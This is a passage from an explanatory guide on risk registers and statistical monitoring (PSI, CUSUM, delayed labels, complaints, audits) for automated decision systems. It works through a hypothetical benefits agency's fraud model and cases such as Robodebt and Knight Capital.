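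| How an instruction can be unsafe | "Suspend payment" at the agency |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agency keeps paying a fraudulent claim |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | An honest claimant loses their income |
| It comes at the wrong time | Payment stops before the letter asking for an explanation arrives |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | An investigator clears the claim, but nobody tells the payment software |

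A team that examines the parts one by one could easily miss the failure in the last row, because it can happen even when no part is faulty. STPA takes more effort and needs people from several departments. The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed liked its attention to people and institutions, but some warned that a diagram of control loops can misrepresent social relations.

Each failure that the team keeps then needs an owner, a signal that someone can count, and an alarm threshold, which is always a compromise between false alarms and late ones. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which concerns general-purpose AI, separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the agency, a director could oversee the register, the head of payments could own an entry, an analyst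 could watch its signal, and an auditor could check that all three do their jobs.

The owner of a risk needs a prepared response, which may be not to release the system. Under NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI risk, organisations first decide whether development or deployment should go ahead, then manage the remaining risks. The builders go through the register again after any change to the model, the data or the benefit rules, because a small update can break an assumption as easily as a large one. *Deployment Corrections* warns about the risk from updates that nobody assesses before release.

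### A complete register entry

The following entry covers the assumption that claimants' pay is regular. This is false for 3% of claimants, too few for the test on past claims to give reliable results about them.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumption | An honest claimant's pay is about the same every month |
| Reason for it | In the past claims, a sudden change in pay was often a sign of undeclared work |
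| Possible failure | The system mistakes irregular pay for undeclared work |
| People at risk | Claimants whose pay changed by more than a quarter between any two of the last six months: 3% of claimants, or about 60 claims a week |
| Harm | Payment stops, and an honest person cannot pay for rent or food |
| Signal | Successful appeals against flags in this group, counted every four weeks |
| Expected value | About 4 |
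| Alarm threshold | 7 or more |
| Second signal | Suspensions in this group that investigators end with full payment; about 9 expected every four weeks |
| Responsible person | The head of payments, or a named deputy, who may act without further approval |
| Response | Keep paying flagged claimants in this group while investigators review their claims, and repay those wrongly suspended |
| Review | After any change to the model, pay data or benefit rules, and at least every six months |
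| Written by | The lead programmer and a caseworker who handles seasonal workers' claims |

The expected number of successful appeals comes from the test. In four weeks the group makes about 235 honest claims. If the system wrongly flags 3.9% of them, the same rate as for everyone else, about nine people lose their payments. If 40% of them appeal and win, the agency sees about four successful appeals, or seven if the group's error rate is twice the average. Even at the average rate, chance alone would set off the alarm about once a year.

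This signal is weak because it depends on people appealing just after they have lost their income. In Robodebt's pilot, most recipients never answered the letter. If only one in ten wrongly flagged claimants wins an appeal, a doubled error rate produces about two successful appeals in four weeks, too few to trigger the alarm. The second signal covers people who never appeal, but it misses honest claimants whom an investigator wrongly finds guilty, and a backlog of cases delays it.

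An increase in errors is also easier to notice because the second signal is a number and not a share. If the error rate in the group doubles, the number of suspensions that end in full payment rises from 9 to 18. The share rises only from 76% to 86%, because most flags are wrong to begin with, and an analyst might mistake that increase for ordinary variation.

### Checks written into the program

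Software can detect some problems without an appeal or an investigation. Programmers have long written assertions, lines of code that check whether a condition is true and raise an error if it is not. The agency could have its software stop and warn someone if more than 1% of claimants appear to lose three quarters of their pay in the same week. If the tax office's feed switched from monthly to weekly earnings, that check would catch the change before the system suspended anyone.

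In 2020, Daniel Kang and colleagues at Stanford University extended the idea to machine learning. Their model assertions flag combinations of inputs and outputs that are probably wrong. If a model detects a car in one frame of a video, misses it in the next and detects it again in the third, it has probably made a mistake, and a program can record this without being given the right answer for any frame. Researchers have since built tools that derive such checks from labelled data, and others that apply them to text from language models.

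The agency could run every claim a second time with the payday moved by two days. If a claim changes from ordinary to suspect, the system is reacting to something that should not matter. The agency learns this without waiting for an outcome label. But an assertion of this kind finds only inconsistency, so a system that flags every seasonal worker, whatever the payday, would pass.

Developers of self-driving cars use safety performance indicators, which are part of the safety standard UL 4600. They first write a safety case, a structured argument that the car is acceptably safe. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold to check whether one claim in that argument still holds. For example, the argument may rely on the car rarely losing track of a pedestrian. If the car loses track of pedestrians more often than the developers assumed, the argument has failed, even if nobody has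 been hit.

Monitoring the named risks helps the agency check whether its reasons for releasing the system still hold. Suppose it accepted a system in which three out of four flags are wrong, because it expected investigators to clear each wrong flag within a week. The time investigators take is then an indicator to monitor. If it reaches two weeks, that reason no longer holds, even if the model is as accurate as ever.

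### How well builders foresee harm

This monitoring depends on whether the builders think of the right risks, and two teams studying the same process can list very different ones. In 2009, two teams in the same trust of England's National Health Service separately used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how staff gave patients two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams divided the process into similar steps and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. They also scored the failures so differently that they would have dealt with different ones first.

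Ecologists use a method for counting animals that can also give a rough estimate, from the overlap, of how many failures both teams missed. If the teams worked independently and every failure was equally easy to find, there were about 147 failures (50 × 50 ÷ 17). Together the teams found 83, which leaves about 64 that neither found. Neither condition quite holds. Obvious failures tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, while the teams may describe the same failure in different words, which makes it too high. Even so, each team probably missed more failures than it found.

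Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had identified the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59%, though with so few incidents the true share could be between about 39% and 77%. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most common kind of failure in the reports. The teams might have found this failure by using the first row of the STPA table, which covers actions that nobody takes, or by checking the hospitals' own database, since the incidents predated their analysis.

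The teams' estimates of how often each failure happened also had little relation to the number of reports. This is weaker evidence against the estimates, since staff do not report every mistake.

Software developers seem to overlook different risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collects the risks that developers described in model cards, the short documents that accompany AI models on the sharing website Hugging Face. It compares these risks with harms in the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports.

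| Kind of risk | Share of risks developers described | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Failures and technical limits | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers were right to worry about bias and technical failure, which account for about half of the incidents. They wrote far less about people who use a system to deceive or defraud others. The agency would have the same gap if it listed many model errors but not the risk that a criminal takes over an honest person's claim.

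The comparison is only indirect evidence about decision systems. Most of the models process language, and their developers often cannot know who will use them or for what. News reports also cover dramatic harms more than slow ones. For instance, social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks that academic researchers described but only 4% of incidents. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues regard the researchers' greater attention to these harms as foresight rather than a mistake.

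Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning as part of their work. When the practitioners tried FMEA, they named possible failures easily but doubted that they could find all of them. Several said that their teams had blind spots, and one worried about "imposing an American lens" on systems used worldwide. The practitioners thought that FMEA and STPA would bring order to work that is often improvised. But they were not safety engineers and had each method explained to them for only about five minutes, so the interviews do not show whether either method finds more harms.

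Records of past failures may help people identify a product's risks. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, November 2026) presents a system that matches a new AI product with similar incidents from a collection of 2,034. In a study, 21 students and researchers drew up plans for assessing a product's risks, then revised them after looking at the incidents. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so more time to think might have helped as much, and people can feel more confident about a plan that is no better.

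A more telling side result of the experiment was that participants, who had not designed the tool, noticed gaps in it. The researchers had described each product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology and the intended users. Participants' comments led them to add 13 more, including which vulnerable groups a system affects and what safeguards already exist.

None of these studies followed a decision system from its builders' list of risks to the harm it later did. The hospital study comes closest, but it concerns drugs and nurses. It gives the agency good reason to have two teams write separate lists and to read old complaints first, but not to assume that its programmers will foresee 59% of the risks.

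### Objections and replies

A register cannot contain a risk that nobody thought of. Risks are especially likely to be missed in a new kind of system, because practitioners may have to anticipate harm before there are users or even a prototype, as *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) observes. Harm may also reach people whom nobody is monitoring. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children and found that harm to one child was often linked to wider harm, which reached children who had never used the system. At the agency, the equivalent is someone who hears about the suspensions and so never claims.

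Builders should list assumptions as well as harms, because a signal attached to an assumption can reveal a problem even when nobody imagined its cause. The agency's programmers might never think of a large employer moving its staff to variable hours. But if they track the share of claimants with irregular pay, they will see it climb from 3% to 5% and know that more people are in the group the system handles badly.

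The other part is an open complaint channel. Practitioners told Rismani and colleagues that they had no rigorous way to find harms after launch unless users, the media or outside auditors reported them. The agency can have someone read a sample of complaints every week, without sorting them into existing categories, and add any new problem to the register. The channel also has to accept complaints about a system that works as intended. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, found that critics often objected to more than malfunctions, since a more effective surveillance tool can still violate people's rights. FMEA and STPA help little here because neither method addresses whether the system should exist.

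Builders may also prefer not to write a risk down. After an accident, people commonly ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and a dated register entry shows that it was. One manager told Rismani and colleagues that teams making decisions about fairness without guidance ask themselves, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Risk and compliance staff told Caetano, Davis and colleagues (*De-Risking Automated Decisions*, 2022) that many organisations tacitly reward people for under-reporting risk.

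Reporting rules can protect programmers who flag risks. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not penalise unintentional breaches that they report promptly. An agency could similarly promise not to punish programmers for the risks they flag, and let staff report risks to an auditor without telling their manager.

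This does not protect the agency, which may still have to hand the register to a court. Leaving a risk out of the register is not safe either, because investigators may find other evidence that staff knew about it, as they found the written warnings about Robodebt years later. An agency that can show it recorded the risk, had a working alarm and responded promptly has a much better defence than one whose staff knew about the problem and kept no record. The main legal risk in the register is an entry with no recorded response.

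Programmers are also far from the people they affect. Caetano and colleagues say that programmers may not understand the field in which an organisation works, and the Australian Actuaries Institute adds that they may be unable to explain technical risks to their managers. Their training can also narrow what they notice, because computer science, Budish (2021) argues, pushes people towards quantities and away from ambiguity. A programmer may therefore list a 2% error in matching records but leave out the humiliation of being accused of fraud, which is harder to measure.

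Outside contributors can supply some of what is missing. *ECHO* (2025), a method for involving other people in anticipating harm, is based on the idea that the same bias can cause different harms depending on who encounters it, where and under what conditions. In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) asked a crowd to anticipate the effects of algorithmic decisions. The answers covered general areas of society and intangible effects as well as familiar concerns such as privacy and bias. For the agency, ten seasonal workers would probably be more useful than a large crowd, because they know what happens when a payment stops in February. The agency would need to pay them for their time and explain the system in plain language. A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that finding such people and bringing them up to speed is costly, which is one reason companies avoid it.

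Consulting people achieves little if the builders can ignore them. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients opposed Smart Check from the start, but the city piloted it anyway.

A risk register can become a formality. Of the 461,181 model cards that Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected, 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, usually because the developer had left the template's instructions in place. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% to 14%. Developers face no consequences for leaving the section blank, and nobody is required to act on the risks they list.

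The agency can make its register harder to ignore by connecting it to the software. The software can block a new version from starting until every entry has an owner and a working signal, and it can forward an alarm to the owner's manager if nobody answers it within two days. Tan and colleagues suggest blocking release when a system misses its criteria and rewarding engineers who meet them, but warn that this fails if the engineers earn more for something else. A programmer whose bonus depends on the amount of fraud detected has little reason to add an entry about seasonal workers.

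Someone from outside can also check whether the entries describe what happens. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a review in which independent assessors establish who is responsible at each stage and interview everyone involved, from managers to the people affected. The researchers tried it on a company's document tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They describe this as early evidence. An assessor at the benefits agency could begin by asking the head of payments, without warning, which alarms would require action that day and what action.

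## How quickly can monitoring detect harm?

The register says the head of payments must act when seven or more claimants with irregular pay win appeals within four weeks. By then, some of them have gone without money for months. The agency has earlier signals, but the earliest are the least useful for telling whether anyone has been harmed.

| Signal | When the agency has it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
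|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as reported pay | The same day | A faulty data feed or a new kind of claimant | Whether the change causes errors |
| Scores and flags | The same day | A sudden rise in suspensions | Whether the flags are correct |
| Complaints | Days to weeks | Problems nobody listed | People who do not complain |
| Flags that investigators override | A week, or more than six with a backlog | Wrongful flags that investigators recognise | Honest people whom they find guilty |
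| Successful appeals | About 12 weeks | Errors that investigators missed | People who give up |
| Later outcomes, such as rent arrears | Months | The harm itself | People the agency has lost touch with |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring techniques, notes that methods based on the distribution of the data need no outcome labels, but the changes they detect may not affect performance. Signals from staff are also hard to interpret. If investigators override fewer flags, the system may have improved, or the investigators may have stopped reading the files. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, adds that overrides and complaints vary with new policies, the season and staff shortages.

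### The population stability index

Banks often monitor a credit model with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the cases a model receives now with those its builders used. The bank sorts cases into bands, for example by score. If eⱼ is the share of cases in band j when the model was built and aⱼ is the share now, then

PSI = Σ (aⱼ − eⱼ) × ln(aⱼ / eⱼ)

The index is zero if no share has changed. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace its usual thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis. The bank does nothing if the index is below 0.10, investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model if it is above 0.25.

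Suppose the benefits agency applies the index to its fraud scores.

| Score band | Share in the test | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| High (flagged) | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

The agency now suspends 200 payments a week instead of 100, but under the usual rule it would take no action. Chance cannot explain the change, because random variation among 2,000 claims in three bands would produce an index of only about 0.001 on average. The index is even less sensitive to changes in small groups. If the share of claimants with irregular pay rises from 3% to 5%, the index for that input is 0.011. The agency would not investigate until the share reached about 10.5%.

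Fixed thresholds also ignore the number of cases. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten bands with no real change, the index exceeded 0.25 in 24% of them. With 500 cases and a real, moderate change (a true index of 0.10), it exceeded 0.25 in only 0.03%. A bank might argue that a change of that size did not justify rebuilding the model, but that would not excuse the false alarms in the smaller samples. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the user first decide how far any band's share may move, then calculate a threshold that depends on the number of cases and bands. The agency could, for instance, tolerate a shift of one percentage point in the share of flagged claims. Someone would have to choose and justify that figure, which banks using the old rule of thumb did not have to do.

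An index that tracks the mix of claims cannot detect a change in what the claims mean, whatever threshold is set. For example, a new law might let claimants keep small casual earnings. If the share of claims with such earnings doesn't change, the index stays at zero while the system keeps flagging people for something that is now legal.

### A chart that adds up small increases

Suppose the tax office changes how it reports overtime, and the system begins to mistake more irregular pay for undeclared work. Claimants with irregular pay make about 60 claims a week. Before the change, the system wrongly flagged about 4% of these, or 2.4 a week. Afterwards it wrongly flags 7.2 a week. The agency's weekly total rises only from 76 to about 81, and even without the change it would vary by chance between about 59 and 93 in 19 weeks out of 20. The PSI for flagged and unflagged claims is about 0.0001.

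A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can detect a lasting increase that is too small to stand out in any one week. Each week the agency takes the previous value of the chart, adds the number of wrongful flags in the group and subtracts a reference value. If the result is negative, it starts again from zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of wrongful flags in week t, and k is the reference value, which lies between the normal rate and the rate the agency wants to detect. For counts like these, the best choice is the difference between the two rates divided by the logarithm of their ratio:

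k = (7.2 − 2.4) / ln(7.2 / 2.4) = 4.8 / ln 3 ≈ 4.4

The agency acts when the chart reaches 5. The counts in the next table are invented, and the tax office's change comes at the start of week 5.

| Week | Wrongful flags in the group | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 6.2 (alarm) |

After the change, the chart rises by an average of 2.8 a week (7.2 − 4.4), so the alarm should come, on average, about two weeks after the extra flags begin to appear in the agency's data. If the flags occur independently, the alarm comes in the first week about one time in five and takes more than two weeks about two times in five. False alarms are on average at least 3⁵, or about 240, weeks apart, where 3 is the ratio of the two rates and 5 is the threshold.

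A CUSUM of the agency's total, with the same protection against false alarms, would take about 37 weeks to detect the same increase, compared with two weeks for the separate count of people with irregular pay. Faster detection is the main benefit of naming a risk in advance. The agency counted this group separately because the programmers had written down that irregular pay might cause the system to make errors.

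The chart works best for the increase it was designed to detect. If wrongful flags in the group rose only to 4 a week, below the reference value, the chart would keep falling back to zero and might not set off an alarm for years. The normal rate of 2.4 is also partly a guess, because the agency's test included too few of these claimants to measure it well. If the true rate were 3.6, the chart would set off false alarms much more often.

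In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a CUSUM chart that keeps re-estimating the normal rate and adjusts its threshold. They tested it on past data for a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for an unchanged version of the model, while a continually retrained version stayed accurate. Such charts are still uncommon in everyday use. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, only a few recent reports describe monitoring of clinical AI in operation.

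### Labels that arrive late

The two weeks begin only when the agency learns which flags were wrongful. If it relies on appeals that take 12 weeks, the alarm comes in week 14, after about 67 extra wrongful flags (14 × 4.8). This assumes that everyone with a wrongful flag appeals and wins. If fewer do, the weekly counts are smaller and the chart climbs more slowly. The table gives expected values, with the same minimum of about 240 weeks between false alarms.

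| How the agency learns that a flag was wrongful | Week of the alarm | Extra wrongful flags by then |
|---|---|---|
| It knows at once | 2 | 10 |
| Investigators decide within a week | 3 | 14 |
| Investigators have a six-week backlog | 8 | 38 |
| Appeals take 12 weeks, and everyone wins one | 14 | 67 |
| Appeals take 12 weeks, and 40% win one | 17 | 82 |
| Appeals take 12 weeks, and 10% win one | 30 | 144 |

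The agency can therefore gain most by getting labels sooner. After the change, the group accounts for about eight flags a week, a tenth of what the investigators can clear. If the investigators decided those cases within a week, the alarm would come in week 3 instead of week 14. Other flagged claimants, some of them also honest, would then wait longer.

In other fields, nobody can get labels sooner; a borrower, for example, may take years to default. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a gradual change in the cases that a mental health model receives. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, and no monitor of the inputs gave a reliable warning. When labels arrived after a week, the alarm was several steps late, and when they arrived after a month, there was no alarm. The month-delay result is weaker evidence because the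 simulation covered only about 33 days, which left almost no time to detect the change once labels began to arrive.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends making better use of scarce labels, for example by choosing the most informative cases to label or by using a substitute outcome that is available sooner. The substitute may be a poor proxy, so someone still has to compare it with the real outcome from time to time. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that does not need labels and is meant to raise an alarm when a change in the data makes a model worse, but not when the change is harmless.

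### Two studies of monitoring without labels

In April 2026 Oleg Solozobov, an independent researcher, published two papers on how much an organisation can detect before any labels arrive. His fraud study used a public dataset of 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored its scores, 52 of its inputs and its uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods. For each period, he combined these measures with the age and completeness of the labels into one overall score.

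Solozobov then added random noise to three inputs. The overall score differed clearly from its value on the unaltered data in all five periods, whether or not he also changed some labels. But when he left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, he detected nothing in any period, although the recorded fraud rate fell to 0.2%.

The second study, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), used 1,370,742 loans that the US company Lending Club made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a model on the 2008 loans and monitored it on loans from the next ten years. Adding noise to borrowers' incomes and debts raised the PSI of the inputs by as much as 1.84. Reversing up to a quarter of the repayment outcomes did not change any monitor's readings in any year.

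That failure was certain in advance, because Solozobov calculated all of these monitors from the inputs and the model's output, and he had changed neither. The studies confirm that such monitors miss changes that affect neither the inputs nor the output, but they cannot show how often real changes are of this kind. The successes are also less impressive than they look, because he measured them against an unaltered copy of the same period, which no real lender has.

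In the loans Solozobov left unaltered, ordinary changes in borrowers and the economy pushed the combined alarm to "critical" in 2011 and to its maximum from 2012 onwards, so a lender would not have noticed a new fault. The test was harsh, since few lenders would use a 2008 model for ten years without updating it. But false alarms also occur elsewhere. Solozobov cites Eck and colleagues, who monitored working supply chain models and found that every test for a change in the data gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

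Both studies used artificial faults and simple models. Neither tested overrides or complaints, although Solozobov lists both among the signals an organisation could use. He set many of the weights and thresholds by judgement and did not check whether acting on the alarms would have led to better decisions. He concludes that organisations still need regular audits that use real outcomes.

Real outcomes can reveal a change that the system's output does not show. The US Veterans Health Administration ranks more than five million patients by their risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied the tenth of patients with the highest scores. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of these patients who died or went into hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the number of false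 positives rose by about 18,288.

Most of that fall happened because deaths and hospital stays became rarer, from 3.8% of all patients to 3.0%. The model found about 48% of the affected patients in both years. Because it always marks a tenth of patients as high-risk, however many are really in danger, anyone who monitored only the number marked as high-risk would have seen no change. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, mostly in the first year of the pandemic. Monitoring the inputs could have detected this but would not have provided a remedy. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to the drift, its performance declined just as much.

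### Random checks of unflagged claims

The agency's charts so far show only wrongful flags, not the 16 frauds a week that go undetected. The standard remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims.

Suppose investigators check 20 of each week's 1,900 unflagged claims. In a year they would check 1,040 claims and should find about nine frauds. The agency could then conclude only that it had missed between about 390 and 1,620 frauds that year. If fraudsters learned to avoid detection and the number of missed frauds doubled, a CUSUM of these checks would take about 84 weeks to detect the increase.

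The checks would also use a quarter of the investigators' capacity, and nearly everyone they questioned would be honest. The agency should keep paying these claimants during the check, so that they lose time and some privacy but no income. Checking 80 claims a week would shorten the delay to about 21 weeks, but no investigators would be left to clear the flags.

The agency could learn more from 20 checks by mostly choosing claims that the system almost flagged, while giving every other claim a small chance of selection. It would then weight each result to correct for that claim's chance of selection. If a claim with a one in 1,000 chance of selection was fraudulent, it would count as 1,000 frauds, so a single unusual case could distort the estimate for the year.

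Random checks are much better at finding common errors than rare ones. If a fault made the system miss most frauds by people with a certain kind of job, the agency could probably detect the fault with a single check of 100 claims from that group. It would first need a reason to suspect the group, which the risk register and complaints can help provide.

### Decisions that prevent the predicted outcome

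A correct warning can look like a false alarm if staff act on it and prevent the harm. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 27 of the 30 cases. The records then contain three cases of septic shock among 100 warnings, and the model appears to have been wrong 97 times.

The hospital could judge the model using only patients who received no extra treatment, but most of them had low scores. Feng and colleagues show that this approach can still work if the hospital compares patients with similar scores and one of two conditions holds. Either doctors' choices about which of those patients to treat are unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment, or those choices distort the results by the same amount throughout. In the second case, the hospital's estimate of the risk is wrong,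 but it can still detect a change in the risk.

Both conditions can fail when doctors come to trust the model more. If they treat almost everyone with a high score, hardly any high-scoring patients remain untreated for comparison. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that when doctors trust a model too much, it can take longer to discover that the model has become worse.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that an organisation in this position has to choose between data from ordinary use and data from an intervention. A hospital could, for example, hide the warning for a few patients chosen at random. That would give a clearer answer, but one of them might miss a helpful treatment. The benefits agency mostly avoids this problem, because whether a claim is fraudulent does not depend on what the agency does next.

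### Small groups and many alarms

The agency can run a separate chart for a smaller group, but it will detect harm more slowly. With six claims a week instead of 60, wrongful flags would rise from 0.24 to 0.72 a week, and the alarm would take about 18 weeks even if the agency learned immediately which flags were wrongful. By then there would have been about nine extra wrongful flags, roughly as many as in the larger group after two weeks. The chart raises an alarm only after a certain number of errors, and in a small group those errors affect a larger share of the people. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would bring the alarm forward to week 11, but the agency could then be sure of an average of only 27 weeks between false alarms.

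False alarms multiply when the agency watches many groups. With 40 charts that each produce one every 240 weeks, staff would deal with one about every six weeks. Shen and colleagues warn that monitoring many measures can overwhelm engineers with false alarms and also lead them to miss real problems. Raising the threshold from 5 to about 8.4 on every chart would bring the overall rate back to roughly one false alarm every 240 weeks. The alarm for irregular pay, which is a strong signal, would then come in week 3 instead of week 2, but the delay for the group with six claims a week would grow from 18 weeks to about 30. The agency should therefore chart only the groups it has some reason to worry about.

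An agency may not know which group each person belongs to. Many organisations do not record ethnicity or disability, sometimes because they fear that doing so would lead to discrimination. The agency could guess ethnicity from names and addresses, but wrong guesses hide part of any difference between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size have wrongful flag rates of 8% and 4%, and the agency puts 80% of each group in the right category. It would measure rates of 7.2% and 4.8%, so the first group's rate would appear to be 1.5 times the second's when it is actually twice as high.

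A voluntary survey would be more accurate, though people who distrust the agency are the least likely to answer. The agency could have a separate body hold the answers and return only totals, which protects privacy but makes it harder to investigate individual cases. Shen and colleagues also ask what to record now in case a group that nobody has yet considered later complains of unfair treatment. Keeping more data helps with such complaints but makes a leak more damaging.

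### Complaints, journalists and outside audits

Complaints require no outcome label, and people can complain about a harm that no programmer foresaw. Complaints can also arrive quickly. Suppose one wrongly flagged person in ten complains straight away, and nobody else does. A chart of complaints from claimants with irregular pay would then trigger an alarm in about week 18, compared with week 30 if one in ten won an appeal.

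Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to use such reports to find groups that a system may be harming, described in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system deals with. After the tax office's change, claimants with irregular pay make 3% of claims but receive about 9% of wrongful flags. If all wrongly flagged claimants are equally likely to complain, this group will also make about 9% of the complaints, three times its share of claims.

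People in some groups complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a group makes at most b times as many reports per harm as the average. If the group makes β times its expected share of reports, its true rate of harm is then at least β/b times the average. With β = 3 and b = 1.5, the rate is at least twice the average. The method has no similar correction for groups that complain less than average. If claimants with irregular pay were a third as likely to complain as others, they would make about 3% of the complaints, and the agency would see nothing unusual.

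Dai and colleagues tested the method on mortgage decisions and on reports of vaccine side effects. It identified groups that researchers already knew to be at greater risk, using only a fraction of the data that had first revealed the problem. Finding a group whose greater risk is not already known is harder, and the method remains untested on that task.

Organisations can discourage complaints by making them difficult, and asking for feedback more often does not necessarily help. In 2025, the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI, which drew about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Responses from an unhappy minority can help find faults but not estimate how common they are. Participants also wanted agreed baselines and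 thresholds, which many organisations lack. The workshops dealt mainly with generative AI and collected opinions, so they do not show how common these difficulties are in simpler decision systems.

Journalists usually get involved later, once enough people have complained or someone has leaked a document. They can publish what an organisation would prefer to ignore, but they choose stories that will interest readers, so they are unlikely to report that a small group is wrongly flagged slightly more often than average. A workshop participant complained that current efforts to track AI incidents depend heavily on news coverage.

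Outside auditors can find harm that its victims cannot recognise. A Black patient whom the health-cost algorithm passed over could not have known that healthier white patients had the same score, so complaints would not have revealed the disparity. Researchers with access to the scores and medical records could measure it. However, audits are slow and depend on access to an organisation's records.

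Complaints about Robodebt came much sooner than appeals could have produced useful statistics, whereas Amsterdam found Smart Check's faults through its own measurements. An organisation can also use one method to follow up another. If a seasonal worker complains to the benefits agency about being wrongly flagged, the agency can run a CUSUM for seasonal workers on earlier weeks' records. If it kept the inputs, scores and decisions, it may then learn roughly when the problem began and whose claims to review.

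## What should be prepared before something goes wrong?

When the alarm for claimants with irregular pay goes off, the system is still suspending about seven honest people in that group every week. The total harm depends on how quickly the agency notices the fault and on how quickly it then acts:

people wrongly suspended = wrongful flags a week × (weeks until the alarm + weeks from the alarm until suspensions stop)

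Suppose the investigators have a six-week backlog, so the alarm comes eight weeks after the tax office's change. At 7.2 wrongful flags a week, the agency will have suspended about 65 honest people if it stops one week after the alarm, and about 130 if it takes ten weeks. If it had noticed the fault after two weeks but still taken ten to stop, the number would be about 86, which is more than if it had noticed after eight weeks and stopped within one.

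A prepared mitigation procedure covers stopping the harm, keeping the service running for everyone else, finding the cause, and providing remedies for the people already harmed. The agency does not need to know the cause before it stops the harm.

### Ways to stop the harm

The effect of switching off the whole fraud system depends on the software around it. If the payment software pays every claim that has no flag, switching off the fraud system lets through about 24 more fraudulent claims a week. If the payment software needs a score before it can pay, all payments stop. NIST advises organisations to work out in advance how switching off one component would affect the rest of the operation.

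Returning to an earlier version is quick if the agency has kept a copy that still runs, but it removes only the faults that came with the new version. In the tax office's case, the data changed, so last year's model might well misread overtime in the same way. An earlier version may also apply rules that are no longer law.

The agency can also raise the score at which it suspends a payment. This takes minutes if the threshold is a setting, and it protects honest people whose scores were barely high enough to be flagged. It does little for people who get very high scores because of the fault, and it lets more fraud through among all other claimants.

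Taking the affected group out of automation is more precise, because the system still handles the other 97% of claims. The software must be able to identify the group, so the risk register defines irregular pay in figures. An entry about "seasonal workers" would be hard to act on if the agency does not record which claimants are seasonal workers.

Any of these measures can fail if the same harm can still happen another way. Australian software cancelled the benefits of 964 job seekers who had not completed compulsory tasks, although a 2022 law required each person's circumstances to be considered first, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The head of the employment department paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024, after what the Ombudsman calls a significant delay. But the pause covered only cancellations under one section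 of the law. The software cancelled the benefits of another 45 people under a different section, and the department did not pause those cancellations until 24 September. The benefits agency should list every program that can stop a payment and check that its switch works on all of them.

### Knight Capital and GPT-4o

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had no procedure for disconnecting software that went wrong. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, reports that a technician failed to copy new code to one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. On 1 August 2012, a setting meant for the new code activated an old, defective function on that server, and the function kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, 212 orders led to four million trades. Knight ultimately lost more than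 $460 million.

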